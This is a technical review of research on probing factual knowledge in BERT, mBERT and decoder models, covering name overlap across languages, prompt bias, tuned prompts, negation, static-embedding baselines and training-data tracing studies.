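LAMA-UHN seems reasonably suitable for testing mBERT with English prompts, since most of its filtering depends on the spelling of English names. It is less suitable for testing the vote, because a fact that passes the English filters can still contain the answer in another language, so part of the vote's lead over English prompts may come from names in other languages. The size of this effect is unknown because Kassner and colleagues report no LAMA-UHN scores for individual languages other than English.

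### The same fact in different languages

Translation can remove or create string overlap. Some of the prompts that Zhao and colleagues list as ones mBERT answered correctly show this when compared with the English names.

| Fact | In English | In another language |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the Beijing College Student Film Festival | The name contains "Beijing" | The Czech prompt keeps the English name, but the answer is "Peking" |
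| Headquarters of the Chicago Stock Exchange | The name contains "Chicago" | The Serbian name has the adjective "Чикашка", but the answer is "Чикаго" |
| Capital of Mobile County | The name contains "Mobile" | The Korean name, "모빌군", also contains the answer, "모빌" |
| Minestrone is a subclass of soup | No overlap | The Chinese name, "意大利雜菜湯", ends with the character for soup |

In Serbian, the exchange and the city share their first four letters, so the name is still a strong clue. A filter that looks for the complete answer would miss this clue. Zhao and colleagues use a broader rule that also counts shared tokens, but they still class this fact as hard to infer from the names. The Chinese example is difficult because the soup's name uses the traditional character for "soup" and the answer uses the simplified one, "汤". Zhao and colleagues treat the two as the same, but mBERT receives different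 characters.

Whether a name still shares a word with the answer in another language often depends on whether people translate the name or only adapt its spelling. *ParaNames 1.0* (2024), which collects names from Wikidata in more than 400 languages, gives the example of "Cuiva Stream", where the word "Stream" appears only in the English name. A prompt about what kind of thing Cuiva Stream is would therefore contain the answer in English but not in the other languages. This could affect many facts, since the string match filter deletes 39 percent of LAMA's English facts about what kind of thing something is.

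A different script doesn't by itself remove an overlap between the subject and the answer, because both usually change script together, as the Korean example shows. It is more likely to weaken naming cues. To use "Jean" as a cue in Russian, mBERT has to associate the Cyrillic spelling "Жан" with French. mBERT correctly gives English as William Howitt's native language when a Japanese prompt spells his name in Japanese characters, but it may have either used the name as a cue or stored the fact.

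Experiments with newer decoder models suggest that a change of script can make names harder to recognise. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave Qwen2.5-7B two names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, and asked in Marathi whether they belonged together. The model answered correctly for 35.1 percent of the pairs in Latin letters and 8.5 percent in Devanagari, the script of Marathi. Part of the gap comes from a tendency to answer "no". Converting the names to Latin letters automatically did not reliably help, but using their usual Latin spellings did. Familiar spelling therefore seems to matter as well as script. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) also identifies trouble matching names as one reason models answer less accurately when a fact has to carry over between scripts.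 Neither experiment tested whether models guess answers from names, but a model that doesn't recognise a name is unlikely to benefit from its associations.

Names that stay the same across languages can help a model recall facts as well as guess them. Keleg and Magdy point out that mBERT's highest-scoring languages on mLAMA all use the Latin script, as do more than 78 percent of the entries in its vocabulary. They suggest that mBERT can apply what it learns about a name in one of these languages to the others. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) proposes the same for a decoder model, which might easily transfer the connection between France and Paris from English to French because both names are spelled the same in the two languages. But if mBERT has learned from English text that "Jean" is a French name, it can use that association in Spanish or Dutch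 too. High scores in Latin-script languages therefore do not show whether mBERT has transferred facts or associations.

### When copying the subject gives a wrong answer

Repeating words from the subject can produce wrong answers as well as right ones. Jiang and colleagues classified more than 400 of mBERT's predictions on X-FACTR. The table gives the percentage of each type, with examples translated into English.

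| Type | Example of a prediction | English | Spanish | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Macintosh 128K is produced by Apple | 19.9 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Repeats the subject | The capital of Bali is Bali | 22.2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |
| Wrong name | Henschel was founded in Italy | 16.7 | 29.1 | 18.7 |
| Uninformative | Switzerland is named after him | 18.2 | 9.8 | 26.8 |
| Wrong type of answer | Nin9 2 5ive was written in the 1880s | 7.9 | 6.1 | 0.0 |
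| Related answer | Christof Lauer used to work in Germany | 7.1 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Not a word | Randy Newman plays D.D | 5.6 | 8.3 | 11.7 |
| Correct but rejected | BMW S1000RR is produced by BMW | 2.4 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Wrong word ending | – | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In all three languages, about a quarter of the predictions are wrong answers that repeat all or part of the subject. Among incorrect predictions, the share is between 28 and 30 percent. Some of these answers are not exact copies. For "Malin Reuterwall plays with ___", mBERT predicts "the Reuterwall team", though Reuterwall played for Sweden's women's football team.

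In the BMW example, the score depends on which answer Wikidata records. BMW's motorcycle division has its own Wikidata entry, BMW Motorrad, so the scoring rule rejects "BMW", which most people would accept. If Wikidata had recorded "BMW", the same copied word would have counted as a known fact.

Copying helps in relations such as manufacturer and hurts in relations such as capital, so its effect on a score depends on the mix of relations in the test. It may also depend on the scoring rule. With typed querying, a model can answer "Bali" only if Bali is on the list of capitals, but it can still answer "Fiat" when choosing among manufacturers. Such lists should therefore rule out more of the wrong copies than of the right ones. There is little sign so far that this makes string overlap more valuable, since English BERT loses about nine points on LAMA-UHN with or without a list.

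## Answers that come from the prompt rather than the subject

A model can also take its answer from the rest of the prompt and largely ignore the subject's name. If "was born in" makes London likely regardless of the subject, a model may predict London for almost everyone and sometimes be right. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, argue that this explains most of BERT's success on LAMA. They tested only English masked language models, mainly the larger BERT.

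### Similar predictions for different facts

Cao and colleagues compared LAMA with a test of their own, WIKI-UNI, in which every answer in a relation is equally common. They used the same 41 relations and treated each one as follows:

1. Draw 50,000 random triples from Wikidata whose object is a single token.
2. Count the triples for each object and find the median count.
3. Delete every object with fewer triples than the median, and randomly cut the others down to the median.

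If the median is 20, a city with 3,000 triples keeps 20 of them and a town with five is dropped. WIKI-UNI has about 70,000 facts, twice as many as LAMA. The table compares the larger BERT's results on the two tests, in percent.

| | LAMA | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the most common answer | 22.04 | 1.68 |
| Facts covered by the five most common answers | 48.03 | 7.78 |
| Prompts that get BERT's most common prediction | 31.09 | 27.12 |
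| Prompts that get its five most common predictions | 57.93 | 52.18 |
| P@1 | 30.36 | 16.47 |

The right answers are far more varied in WIKI-UNI than in the earlier test, but BERT's predictions are nearly as concentrated. In more than half of the relations, the correlation between how often BERT gave each answer on the two tests was above 0.8. The larger RoBERTa behaved similarly, and its P@1 fell from 23.65 percent on the earlier test to 13.59 percent on WIKI-UNI.

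The fall in P@1 probably has more than one cause. BERT gains less from favouring common answers, but WIKI-UNI's subjects may also be more obscure. LAMA's facts match sentences in English Wikipedia summaries, while WIKI-UNI draws at random from Wikidata, which covers many people and places that Wikipedia hardly mentions. The 14-point difference is therefore not a reliable measure of how much guessing contributed to the LAMA score.

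BERT's 16.47 percent is also almost ten times the 1.68 percent that a model could be expected to score if it ignored the subject, so BERT must be using the subject for most of its correct answers on WIKI-UNI. However, it may be using only the subject's name, because WIKI-UNI's construction does not remove names that contain or suggest the answer. In the earlier guessing formula, an even spread of answers lowers the success rate of guesses, but not to zero.

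### Predictions without a subject

Cao and colleagues masked the subject as well as the object to see what the prompt contributes by itself. They gave BERT "___ was born in ___" and recorded its probabilities for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these prompt-only predictions correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions for the full WIKI-UNI prompts. Cao and colleagues conclude that BERT makes "guided" guesses, in which the prompt sets the likely answers and the subject moderately influences the choice.

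This result is more informative on WIKI-UNI than it would be on LAMA, because a model that answered every WIKI-UNI question correctly would give each answer equally often. But the correlation compares only how often each answer appears overall. If a model answers correctly whenever it retrieves a fact and outputs "London" whenever it doesn't, its totals would also resemble the prompt-only predictions, even though the prompt would be responsible mainly for its wrong answers.

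Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, measured how many right answers the prompt can supply alone. For each relation, they masked the subject, took the answer that the smaller BERT rated highest, and used it for every fact. With LAMA's own templates and typed querying, this was right for 5.2 percent of LAMA's facts, while BERT scored 37.1 percent with the full prompts. The answers BERT favours from the prompt alone often differ from the test's most common answers. For example, BERT gives "Christian" a probability of about 90 percent in "is affiliated with the ___ religion", but the most common answer in LAMA is Islam.

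This is good evidence against the strongest version of Cao and colleagues' claim, at least for LAMA's original templates. It doesn't set an upper limit on the prompt's influence, because a prompt could narrow the choice to a few answers while the name determines which one the model gives.

Xu and colleagues also tried to remove the prompt's preference. Let v(T, x) be the model's final vector at the blank for template T and subject x, and v(T, mask) the vector when the subject is masked. They subtracted one from the other and computed the scores of the candidate answers from the result:

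v′ = v(T, x) − v(T, mask)

With LAMA's templates, this raised the smaller BERT's score on WIKI-UNI from 20.0 to 24.2 percent and lowered its score on LAMA from 37.1 to 32.4 percent. The score of Llama-2-7B, a decoder model, also rose on WIKI-UNI, from 27.5 to 31.9 percent, and fell on LAMA, from 51.9 to 48.4 percent.

The gain on WIKI-UNI suggests that the prompt had kept the model from giving some correct answers. For the hockey player Tuukka Rask's position, for instance, BERT's prediction changed from "forward" to the correct "goaltender". The loss on LAMA is harder to interpret, because the subtraction penalises an answer the prompt favours even when the model has stored the fact.

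### Why some prompts score higher

Jiang and colleagues raised BERT's score by searching for better templates, and saw the higher score as a tighter lower bound on what BERT knows. Cao and colleagues suspected that the better templates merely fit the test. They compared each template's prompt-only predictions with the distribution of recorded answers using KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

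| Relation | Template | P@1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work location | [X] used to work in [Y] | 11.01 | 19.07 |
| Work location | [X] was born in [Y] | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Citizenship | [X] is [Y] citizen | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | [X] returned to [Y] | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Instance of | [X] is a [Y] | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| Instance of | [X] is a small [Y] | 52.60 | 13.98 |

In tests of where people worked, a template that uses "was born in" scores nearly four times as high as one that mentions work. Cao and colleagues explain that "was born in" makes BERT favour answers that happen to be common among the workplaces in LAMA. Across all relations, the sets of templates with higher scores also had lower divergence between the answers they led BERT to favour and the correct answers in LAMA.

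However, some of Cao and colleagues' other results suggest that the type of answer matters more than the frequency of particular cities. The prompt "used to work in" doesn't make clear that the answer should be a city, because people also work in advertising or in a factory. When they put ten solved examples in front of this prompt, the share of predictions naming a city rose by 71 points, so at most 29 percent were cities before. P@1 rose by 26 points to about 37 percent, almost as high as with "was born in". Examples also raised the citizenship score from 0 to 43.4 percent without any change to the template.

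Results from typed querying, which rules out answers of the wrong type, support this explanation. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the templates that Jiang and colleagues found scored only one point higher than LAMA's on the smaller BERT (38.1 against 37.1 percent) and 1.5 points higher on the larger one. The "instance of" relation is a better example of fitting the test. The solved examples raised its score by only two points, so answer type can hardly explain the 22-point gain from adding "small".

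Across all relations, ten examples raised BERT's P@1 from 30.4 to 36.2 percent but did little to help it choose among answers of the right type. The correct answer's rank among such answers rose for 33 percent of the facts, fell for 31 percent and stayed the same for the rest.

Cao and colleagues also put a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph before each prompt. P@1 rose from 34.8 to 64.1 percent when the paragraph contained the answer, and fell slightly, from 25.4 to 23.3 percent, when it didn't. When they masked the answer in the paragraph, part of the gain remained, mostly where BERT could predict the masked word from the surrounding text. A high score with added text is therefore weak evidence that the model has stored the facts.

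Even when the prompt states the answer, BERT presumably relies partly on what it learned in training. *AutoPrompt* tested it on sentences that stated a fact and asked for the object. Replacing the true object with a false one, such as Yorkshire for an actor born in Yokohama, reduced accuracy with the paper's best prompts from 90.7 to 56.4 percent, but did not reduce the accuracy of a conventional extraction program.

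### Tuned prompts and untrained networks

AutoPrompt, the method after which that paper is named, searches for prompts automatically. It starts with the subject, five or seven placeholder tokens and the blank. Using up to a thousand known facts per relation, none of them in LAMA, a program repeatedly:

1. estimates which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the right answers,
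2. tries the best candidates on another batch of facts,
3. keeps the token that works best.

The resulting prompts are barely readable. One prompt for the kind of music a person plays is "Hall Overton fireplacemade antique son alto ___". The method raised the smaller BERT's P@1 on LAMA from 31.1 to 43.3 percent, which its inventors took as proof that BERT contains more facts than earlier tests had shown.

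The prompts could not include names or recorded answers, but they could still make one answer very likely. Zhong and colleagues found that the prompt for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", made BERT answer "bishop" for every subject. Adding a single word to a prompt can also make an answer much more likely. BERT predicted "bishop" for 9.5 percent of people with "has the position of ___" and for 50.9 percent with "has the position of a ___". In LAMA, "bishop" is the correct answer for 27.3 percent.

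Their own method, OptiPrompt, tunes vectors instead of words. It adjusts them to minimise

L = −(1/n) Σ log P(object | subject, prompt)

where the sum runs over n known facts about one relation. BERT's parameters stay fixed. As a control, Zhong and colleagues also tuned prompts for an untrained network with random parameters, whose correct answers could come only from the tuning.

The table gives P@1 in percent for the smaller BERT and its random counterpart.

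| Relation | BERT, LAMA's template | BERT, OptiPrompt | Random network, OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 62.1 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| Native language | 72.2 | 86.8 | 60.1 |
| Religion | 0.6 | 76.5 | 53.7 |
| Continent | 25.4 | 86.3 | 72.3 |
| Record label | 9.6 | 45.5 | 37.5 |

Tuning raises BERT's score on the relations where the random network also does well. These relations have one very common answer, and the random network gets nearly all its points by repeating it. Tuning doesn't help with capitals or birthplaces, where no single answer covers many facts.

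On a slightly smaller set of facts, OptiPrompt averaged 50.8 percent with BERT and 19.9 percent with the random network. Subtracting the second figure from the first doesn't give the share of recalled facts, because a trained model may give tuning more ways to exploit patterns. AutoPrompt, for example, scored 0 percent with the random network, but with BERT it produced the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time in six relations.

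Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. They counted a fact as easy if their word-counting classifier or one of two reset and retrained versions of BERT could predict it from the tuning facts. The other 69 percent were hard.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA's templates | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues' best templates | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
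| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beats LAMA's templates by 27 points on easy facts but by only two on hard ones. OptiPrompt beats them by nearly nine points on hard facts, so it may well retrieve some facts that the templates miss. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts could still be predictable from the tuning data in ways their classifiers did not detect.

Xu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Always giving the answer the model ranks highest for the prompt without a subject scores 5.2 percent on LAMA with LAMA's own templates, 13.5 percent with AutoPrompt and 16.5 percent with OptiPrompt. After they subtracted the prompt-only vectors, all the prompt types in the table scored between 31 and 34 percent with the smaller BERT.

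### Negation and misleading words

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, kept the subject in LAMA's sentences but changed their meaning by inserting a word such as "not". They then checked whether the top prediction changed, since a right answer to the original sentence should be wrong for the negated one.

The larger BERT often gave the same answer when the prompt was negated. It predicted "Paris" for both "Marcel Oopa died in the city of ___" and "Marcel Oopa did not die in the city of ___", with almost the same probability. Its top prediction was unchanged for 45 percent of the facts in many-to-one relations and 54 percent in many-to-many relations. For capitals, it was unchanged for only 23 percent, partly because BERT completed "The capital of X is not ___" with words such as "listed" or "known". Transformer-XL, a decoder model,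 kept the same answer for 89 percent of the facts about capitals.

In another experiment, they trained a small BERT on invented statements of the form "x is good" and "x is not bad". It memorised about 90 percent of both kinds, but got only 20 percent right when it had to infer a statement from others. After further training to label statements as true or false, it classified all the new statements correctly. BERT can evidently learn negation, but its usual training doesn't teach it well.

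Kassner and Schütze also placed a wrong answer and a question mark before the prompt, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". They used only prompts that the larger BERT had completed correctly. The table shows the percentage it then got wrong, depending on the added word.

| Relations | Random word | Another answer from the relation | Wrong answer BERT had ranked high | Same, followed by 20 neutral sentences |
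|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 12.7 | 20.6 | 30.1 | 28.1 |
| Other many-to-one | 22.1 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 41.2 |
| Many-to-many | 26.6 | 55.3 | 58.7 | 43.9 |
| Birthplaces (Google-RE) | 11.7 | 44.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |

For Anatoly Alexine's birthplace, BERT gave "Moscow" a probability of about 30 percent and "Kiev" about 20 percent. Adding "Kiev?" before the prompt raised "Kiev" to nearly 100 percent and lowered "Moscow" to 0.2 percent. BERT's answers about capitals were much more stable, which fits the other evidence that they depend on the particular subject.

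Kassner and Schütze conclude that BERT's answers come from something closer to shallow pattern matching than to recall. The tests show that BERT doesn't treat a prompt as a claim to complete truthfully, but they are weaker evidence about what it has stored. BERT is trained to predict words in ordinary text, where a recently mentioned city is quite likely to come up again. People also tend to write that someone was *not* born in a place when readers might have thought they were. A model could have stored Alexine's birthplace and still make these predictions.

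### A baseline that receives no prompt

Dufter, Kassner and Schütze (2021), in *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?*, removed the relation and kept only the subject. They used fastText, a program that learns one fixed vector for each token from the text around it. Given a subject, they chose the candidate object whose vector pointed in the most similar direction:

answer = the c with the largest (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

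Here q is the subject's vector and c is a candidate's. For names of several tokens, they averaged the token vectors. The method works only with a list of candidates, as in typed querying, because only the list indicates which relation is being tested. Given a list of languages, it might pick "French" as the closest to "Jean Marais". But it can't distinguish a person's birthplace from their place of death if the two lists contain the same cities.

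With a vocabulary of a million tokens, fastText scored 41.2 percent on LAMA, slightly above the smaller BERT's 39.6. On LAMA-UHN, which leaves out many facts where a name hints at the answer, fastText scored 33.4 percent and BERT 30.7. A model can therefore score about 40 percent with typed querying without representing the relation at all.

fastText depends heavily on having whole names in its vocabulary. With 30,000 tokens, about as many as BERT has, it scored only 16.4 percent. BERT also works without a list, since it can usually infer from the prompt what type of answer to give. Similar averages don't show that the two methods get the same facts right, either. BERT's answers were less varied: on average it used 85 of the 151 possible objects in a relation, and fastText used 119. Without the facts that have the relation's most common answer, BERT's score fell to 35.7 percent and fastText's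 rose to 42.5.

Dufter and colleagues repeated the comparison for mBERT on mLAMA in nine other languages, training fastText separately on each language's Wikipedia. The table shows P@1 in percent, with fastText's best score for each language.

| Language | Fixed answers | mBERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.6 | 33.6 | 36.6 |
| Turkish | 23.5 | 33.8 | 36.1 |
| German | 22.3 | 31.5 | 32.5 |
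| Finnish | 21.3 | 20.6 | 30.9 |
| Korean | 21.7 | 18.9 | 31.5 |
| Hebrew | 22.9 | 17.5 | 33.7 |
| Arabic | 21.9 | 17.2 | 31.7 |
| Japanese | 21.3 | 15.1 | 27.0 |
| Thai | 23.7 | 13.5 | 31.8 |

In six of the nine languages, mBERT scores lower than a baseline that always gives each relation's most common answer. fastText beats both in every language. A lack of text can't fully explain mBERT's low scores in Thai or Japanese, because fastText learned from those Wikipedias and did much better. fastText's larger vocabulary for each language probably helps, since mBERT has to build many of the same names from small fragments.

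### Controls in other languages

Among these studies, only the one with static vectors covers languages other than English.

| Control | Models | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common answers (WIKI-UNI) | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 | English |
| Masked subject | BERT, RoBERTa, Llama 2 | English |
| Tuned prompts with random networks | BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT | English |
| Negation and misleading words | BERT, ELMo, Transformer-XL | English |
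| Static vectors | BERT, mBERT | English and nine others |

GeoMLAMA is the nearest equivalent to prompt-only prediction in other languages. Yin and colleagues also scored its prompts without the country's name and concluded that the multilingual models had no built-in preference for American customs. Because this result concerns customs, it provides little evidence about how the models predict birthplaces or employers.

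The missing controls matter because mBERT's most frequent answers change with the language. Kassner and colleagues found this for countries of origin. Keleg and Magdy found it for religion, where the most frequent prediction was Christianity in Armenian, Buddhism in Thai and Korean, and Hinduism in Tamil. These preferences could come from the wording of the prompt, from the spelling of the subjects' names in each language, or from the language itself. Masking the subjects in mLAMA's existing prompts would help separate the effect of the names from the other two. It would also show whether a language scores high merely because the model's most frequent answers to its prompts are often correct in the test.

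## Tracing correct answers to the training text

Researchers can also check whether a model's training text contained a fact the model gets right, whereas masking the subject or rewording the prompt only shows how the model behaves. Suppose mBERT correctly names the network of an American television series in Albanian, but the Albanian Wikipedia never mentions the series and the network together. In that case, mBERT either learned the fact from text in another language or guessed. This check is possible for mBERT because it was trained on Wikipedia, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of Wikipedia's text.

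### Correct answers missing from Wikipedia

Zhao and colleagues took the facts that mBERT answered correctly in each language and searched for them in that language's Wikipedia from late 2018. They kept only the running text, without lists, tables or headings, and split it into passages of at most 512 tokens, the longest input mBERT can read. If any passage contained the names of both the subject and the object, they counted the fact as present. Otherwise they counted it as absent. They then sorted the absent facts into three groups:

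- **Shared tokens:** the subject and the object have a word piece in common, as in "Sega Sports R&D is owned by Sega".
- **Naming cues:** the fact belongs to one of five relations in which names often suggest the answer. These are native language, language used, citizenship, religion, and the country where a place is.
- **Others:** all remaining facts, such as "Crime & Punishment originally aired on NBC".

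The table shows what share of mBERT's correct answers the search did not find, and how many of these fell into each group.

| Language | Correct answers not found | Shared tokens | Naming cues | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6% | 51 | 9 | 352 |
| German | 22% | 115 | 339 | 760 |
| Dutch | 30% | 421 | 295 | 851 |
| Hungarian | 33% | 198 | 163 | 9 |
| Afrikaans | 76% | 234 | 178 | 264 |
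| Albanian | 62% | 8 | 17 | 364 |
| Slovenian | 47% | 10 | 6 | 92 |
| Japanese | 7% | 14 | 7 | 2 |

Across all 53 languages, the search failed to find about 14,600 correct answers. Of these, 25.8 percent had shared tokens and 22.0 percent had naming cues. The other 52.2 percent had neither, and Zhao and colleagues consider transfer from another language likely for these. They conclude that mBERT transfers facts between languages, but only to a limited extent.

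The English row helps check the method. mLAMA's facts come from the English Wikipedia, so nearly all of them should be in the English text, yet the search missed 412 of mBERT's correct English answers. One was that Aleksandar Novaković was born in Belgrade. An article may give a person's full name once and then use only the surname or "he", and a search for the full name would miss those later sentences.

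The search probably misses more in other languages. Inflected names, such as the Czech "Lucembursku", do not match the dictionary forms in the test. In Cebuano, the search failed to find that Kuala Lumpur is the capital of Malaysia, but the test lists the city as "Kuala Lumpur (estado)", and ordinary sentences rarely include the bracketed label. In Afrikaans, it failed to find that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. The Afrikaans Wikipedia very likely has a passage that mentions both, so a fault in the search or in the text it covered may explain much of the 76 percent figure.

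String matching can also count a fact as present when the text never states it. For example, a passage can mention a painter and Paris without saying that the painter was born there.

The three groups are also rough. All absent facts about native languages count as naming cues, whether or not the name helps, unless the subject and object share tokens. Facts about birthplaces never count as naming cues, so Jean-Baptiste-Claude Chatelain's birth in Paris is in the "others" group in Danish and Swedish, although his name is obviously French. The same group includes the Latvian statement that Italy's national football team is a member of FIFA, which a model could guess from the word for football. The 52.2 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many absent facts mBERT transferred.

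### Counting how often a fact appears

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* measured how often facts appear in the training text, not only whether they do. It tested OLMo-7B, a decoder model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object of each fact. The share of correct answers rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count, with a correlation of 0.93.

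For each language, the researchers found the count threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Only seven correct English answers fell below the threshold, compared with 209 in Arabic, 330 in Russian and 384 in Catalan. The researchers attribute these unexpected correct answers mainly to transfer from English.

However, "low frequency" can still mean thousands of documents, since the threshold was 3,485 in Arabic and 2,506 in Catalan. The counts also mix languages that share a script, because a search for "France" and "Paris" finds both English and French documents. Many of the surprising successes were about continents and religions, which are easy to guess. The researchers note that separating transfer from learning by repetition would require changing the training text.

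### The effect of co-occurrence on predictions

A correlation between counts and correct answers does not show that the counts cause the answers. Elazar and colleagues tried to estimate the causal effect in 32 English masked language models without retraining them on altered text. They considered three shortcuts a model could take:

- It repeats the object from an exact sentence in its training text.
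- It predicts the object that appears most often with the template, whoever the subject is.
- It predicts the object that appears most often with the subject, whatever the relation is.

They began with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, facts about the world affect how often a subject and an object appear together. These counts and the available wordings affect which sentences people write. Those sentences make up the training text, which shapes the model and its predictions.

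The graph identifies confounders, which are factors that affect both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, the exact sentence "Edmonton is the capital city of Alberta" is more likely to appear in the text if people often mention Edmonton and Alberta together. Frequent mentions could also lead a model to predict "Alberta" without that sentence. To separate the two, one has to compare cases with similar counts. If X is the supposed cause, Y the prediction and Z the confounders, then

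P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Here "do(X)" means setting X to a value rather than just observing it. The effect is the difference between the results for X = 1 and X = 0.

To estimate the effect of the third shortcut, the researchers paired each subject's most frequent object with its second most frequent one. The web browser Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256. If the model ignores the relation, it should favour "Apple" in every prompt about Safari. It did predict "Apple" for "Safari is a product of ___", but it predicted "Boeing" for "Safari was sold to ___". The researchers wrote 194 templates like the "sold to" one, which ask for the same type of answer but express a different relation.

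To illustrate the adjustment with invented numbers, suppose half of the pairs share few sentences and half share many. In the first half, the model predicts the most frequent object 20 percent of the time and the runner-up 10 percent. In the second half, the figures are 40 and 20 percent. The estimated effect is 0.5 × (20 − 10) + 0.5 × (40 − 20) = 15 percentage points.

The next table gives the estimates in percentage points. The researchers trained the RoBERTa model themselves on BERT's training text, because RoBERTa's original training text is not public.

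| Model | Exact sentence | Object most common with template | Object most common with subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT, larger | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| Average of 25 retrained BERTs | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, largest | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa, smaller, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |
| Always gives the recorded answer | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The smaller BERT becomes about 18.5 points more likely to predict an object when that object is the one that appears most often with the subject. The control in the last row suggests that correct answers alone would not produce such large effects. In models with random parameters, the effects of exact sentences and of the subject's most common object were also close to zero.

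In the 25 retrained BERTs, the effect of the subject's most common object varied widely between relations. It was about 58 points for manufacturers and for "capital of", but only 2 points for birthplaces and zero for occupations. BERT's high scores on capitals are among the best evidence that it uses information about particular subjects, but the large effect for capitals suggests that this information may often be which names appear together, rather than which city is the capital of which place.

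All these estimates assume that the researchers measured every factor that affects both the cause and the outcome. No test can confirm this, and they probably did not measure one such factor, the overlap between the subject's name and the answer. Every sentence about the Honda Fit contains the word "Honda", so the answer necessarily appears often with the subject, but a model could also predict it by copying the name. The manufacturer relation, which shows the largest effect, is also the one where names most often contain the answer.

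Two features of the method could also affect the third estimate. The researchers sorted the counts into five broad ranges, so Paris and France, with 31,535 shared sentences, fall into the same range as Paris and Germany, with 3,042. The adjustment may therefore leave large differences in frequency uncorrected. Some of the extra templates also contain "not", as in "Paris is not the capital of ___". BERT often ignores negation, which may account for part of the apparent effect of co-occurrence.

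### Removing facts from Persian text

Oji and colleagues changed the training text, though for decoder models rather than masked ones. They started with an English model of 572 million parameters, trained on 187 billion tokens of English text and code. They continued its training on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian web text, mixed with some of the original data to preserve its English ability. They then repeated this second stage with different sentences removed from the Persian text.

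The test has 500 facts, 25 for each of 20 relations. For each fact, the researchers put five possible answers into Persian sentences written by a native speaker. The model's choice was the answer that gave the sentences the highest average log probability per token. A random choice would be right 20 percent of the time.

The researchers prepared two sets of distractors, the wrong answers the model has to reject. The random distractors are other answers from the same relation. The hard ones are close to the right answer, such as a country's largest city other than its capital, or a company's direct competitors. They used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to propose the hard distractors and checked that all of them were false.

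| Training | Persian text removed | Accuracy, hard distractors | Accuracy, random distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | – | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| Persian only | None | 35.0 | 43.8 |
| English, then all Persian text | None | 46.6 | 61.6 |
| Without sentences that mention subject and object | 0.6% | 40.0 | 54.2 |
| Without any sentence that mentions the subject | 8.5% | 32.4 | 42.4 |
| With neutral sentences in place of those about the subject | 8.1% | 28.0 | 35.2 |
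| Without random sentences that mention no test names | 7.8% | 47.2 | 61.4 |

Removing the sentences that mention both names lowered accuracy on hard distractors by 6.6 points, and removing every mention of the subjects lowered it by 14.2. The amount of missing text cannot explain the loss, because removing nearly as much random text had no effect. The model's English accuracy also hardly changed between versions, so it had not simply lost the facts.

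The model trained without any Persian mentions of the subjects scored 32.4 percent, 6.4 points above the English-only model. This gap is the experiment's evidence for transfer, but the evidence is modest because, with 500 facts, each score has a margin of error of about four points.

A comparison with the English answers strengthens the case. When the model without Persian mentions was right in English, it was right in Persian 39.9 percent of the time. When it was wrong in English, it was right in Persian only 24.4 percent of the time. For the English-only model, the figures were 27.5 and 24.1 percent, so the gap is not just a matter of some facts being easier in both languages. If guesses succeed 24.4 percent of the time, the earlier guessing formula gives

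k = (0.399 − 0.244) / (1 − 0.244) = 0.21

By this estimate, the model could recall in Persian about a fifth of the facts it got right in English.

The result varied by relation. When mentions of the subjects were left out of the Persian text, accuracy fell from 96 to 48 percent on matching capitals to countries and from 92 to 52 percent on continents. The model had apparently learned many of these facts directly from that text. Accuracy on places of death was close to the English-only model's even with all the Persian text, so there was little gain to lose.

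It is unclear whether seeing a name in Persian helps the model connect it to English facts. Replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that contain the name lowered accuracy from 32.4 to 28.0 percent. But when the researchers used questions instead of fill-in-the-blank statements, the neutral sentences raised average accuracy from 28.2 to 31.1 percent.

### Persian and general facts

Of the 500 facts, 114 have subjects connected with Iran or the Persian-speaking world. The other 386, which the researchers call general facts, have globally famous subjects. The choice of distractors determines which group looks easier. The table gives Persian accuracy, in percent, on facts the model got right in English.

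| Training | General, hard | Persian-related, hard | General, random | Persian-related, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 27.4 | 29.2 | 31.8 | 44.2 |
| English, then Persian without the subjects | 41.5 | 25.0 | 48.7 | 55.2 |

The model seems to transfer Persian-related facts better than general ones when the distractors are random, but it does much worse on them when the distractors are hard. A Persian name helps the model choose a city when only one of the five is Iranian, but not when all five are. The English-only model also does better on Persian-related facts with random distractors, so this advantage does not depend on learning Persian. Someone who used only the random set could conclude that facts about Iran transfer especially well.

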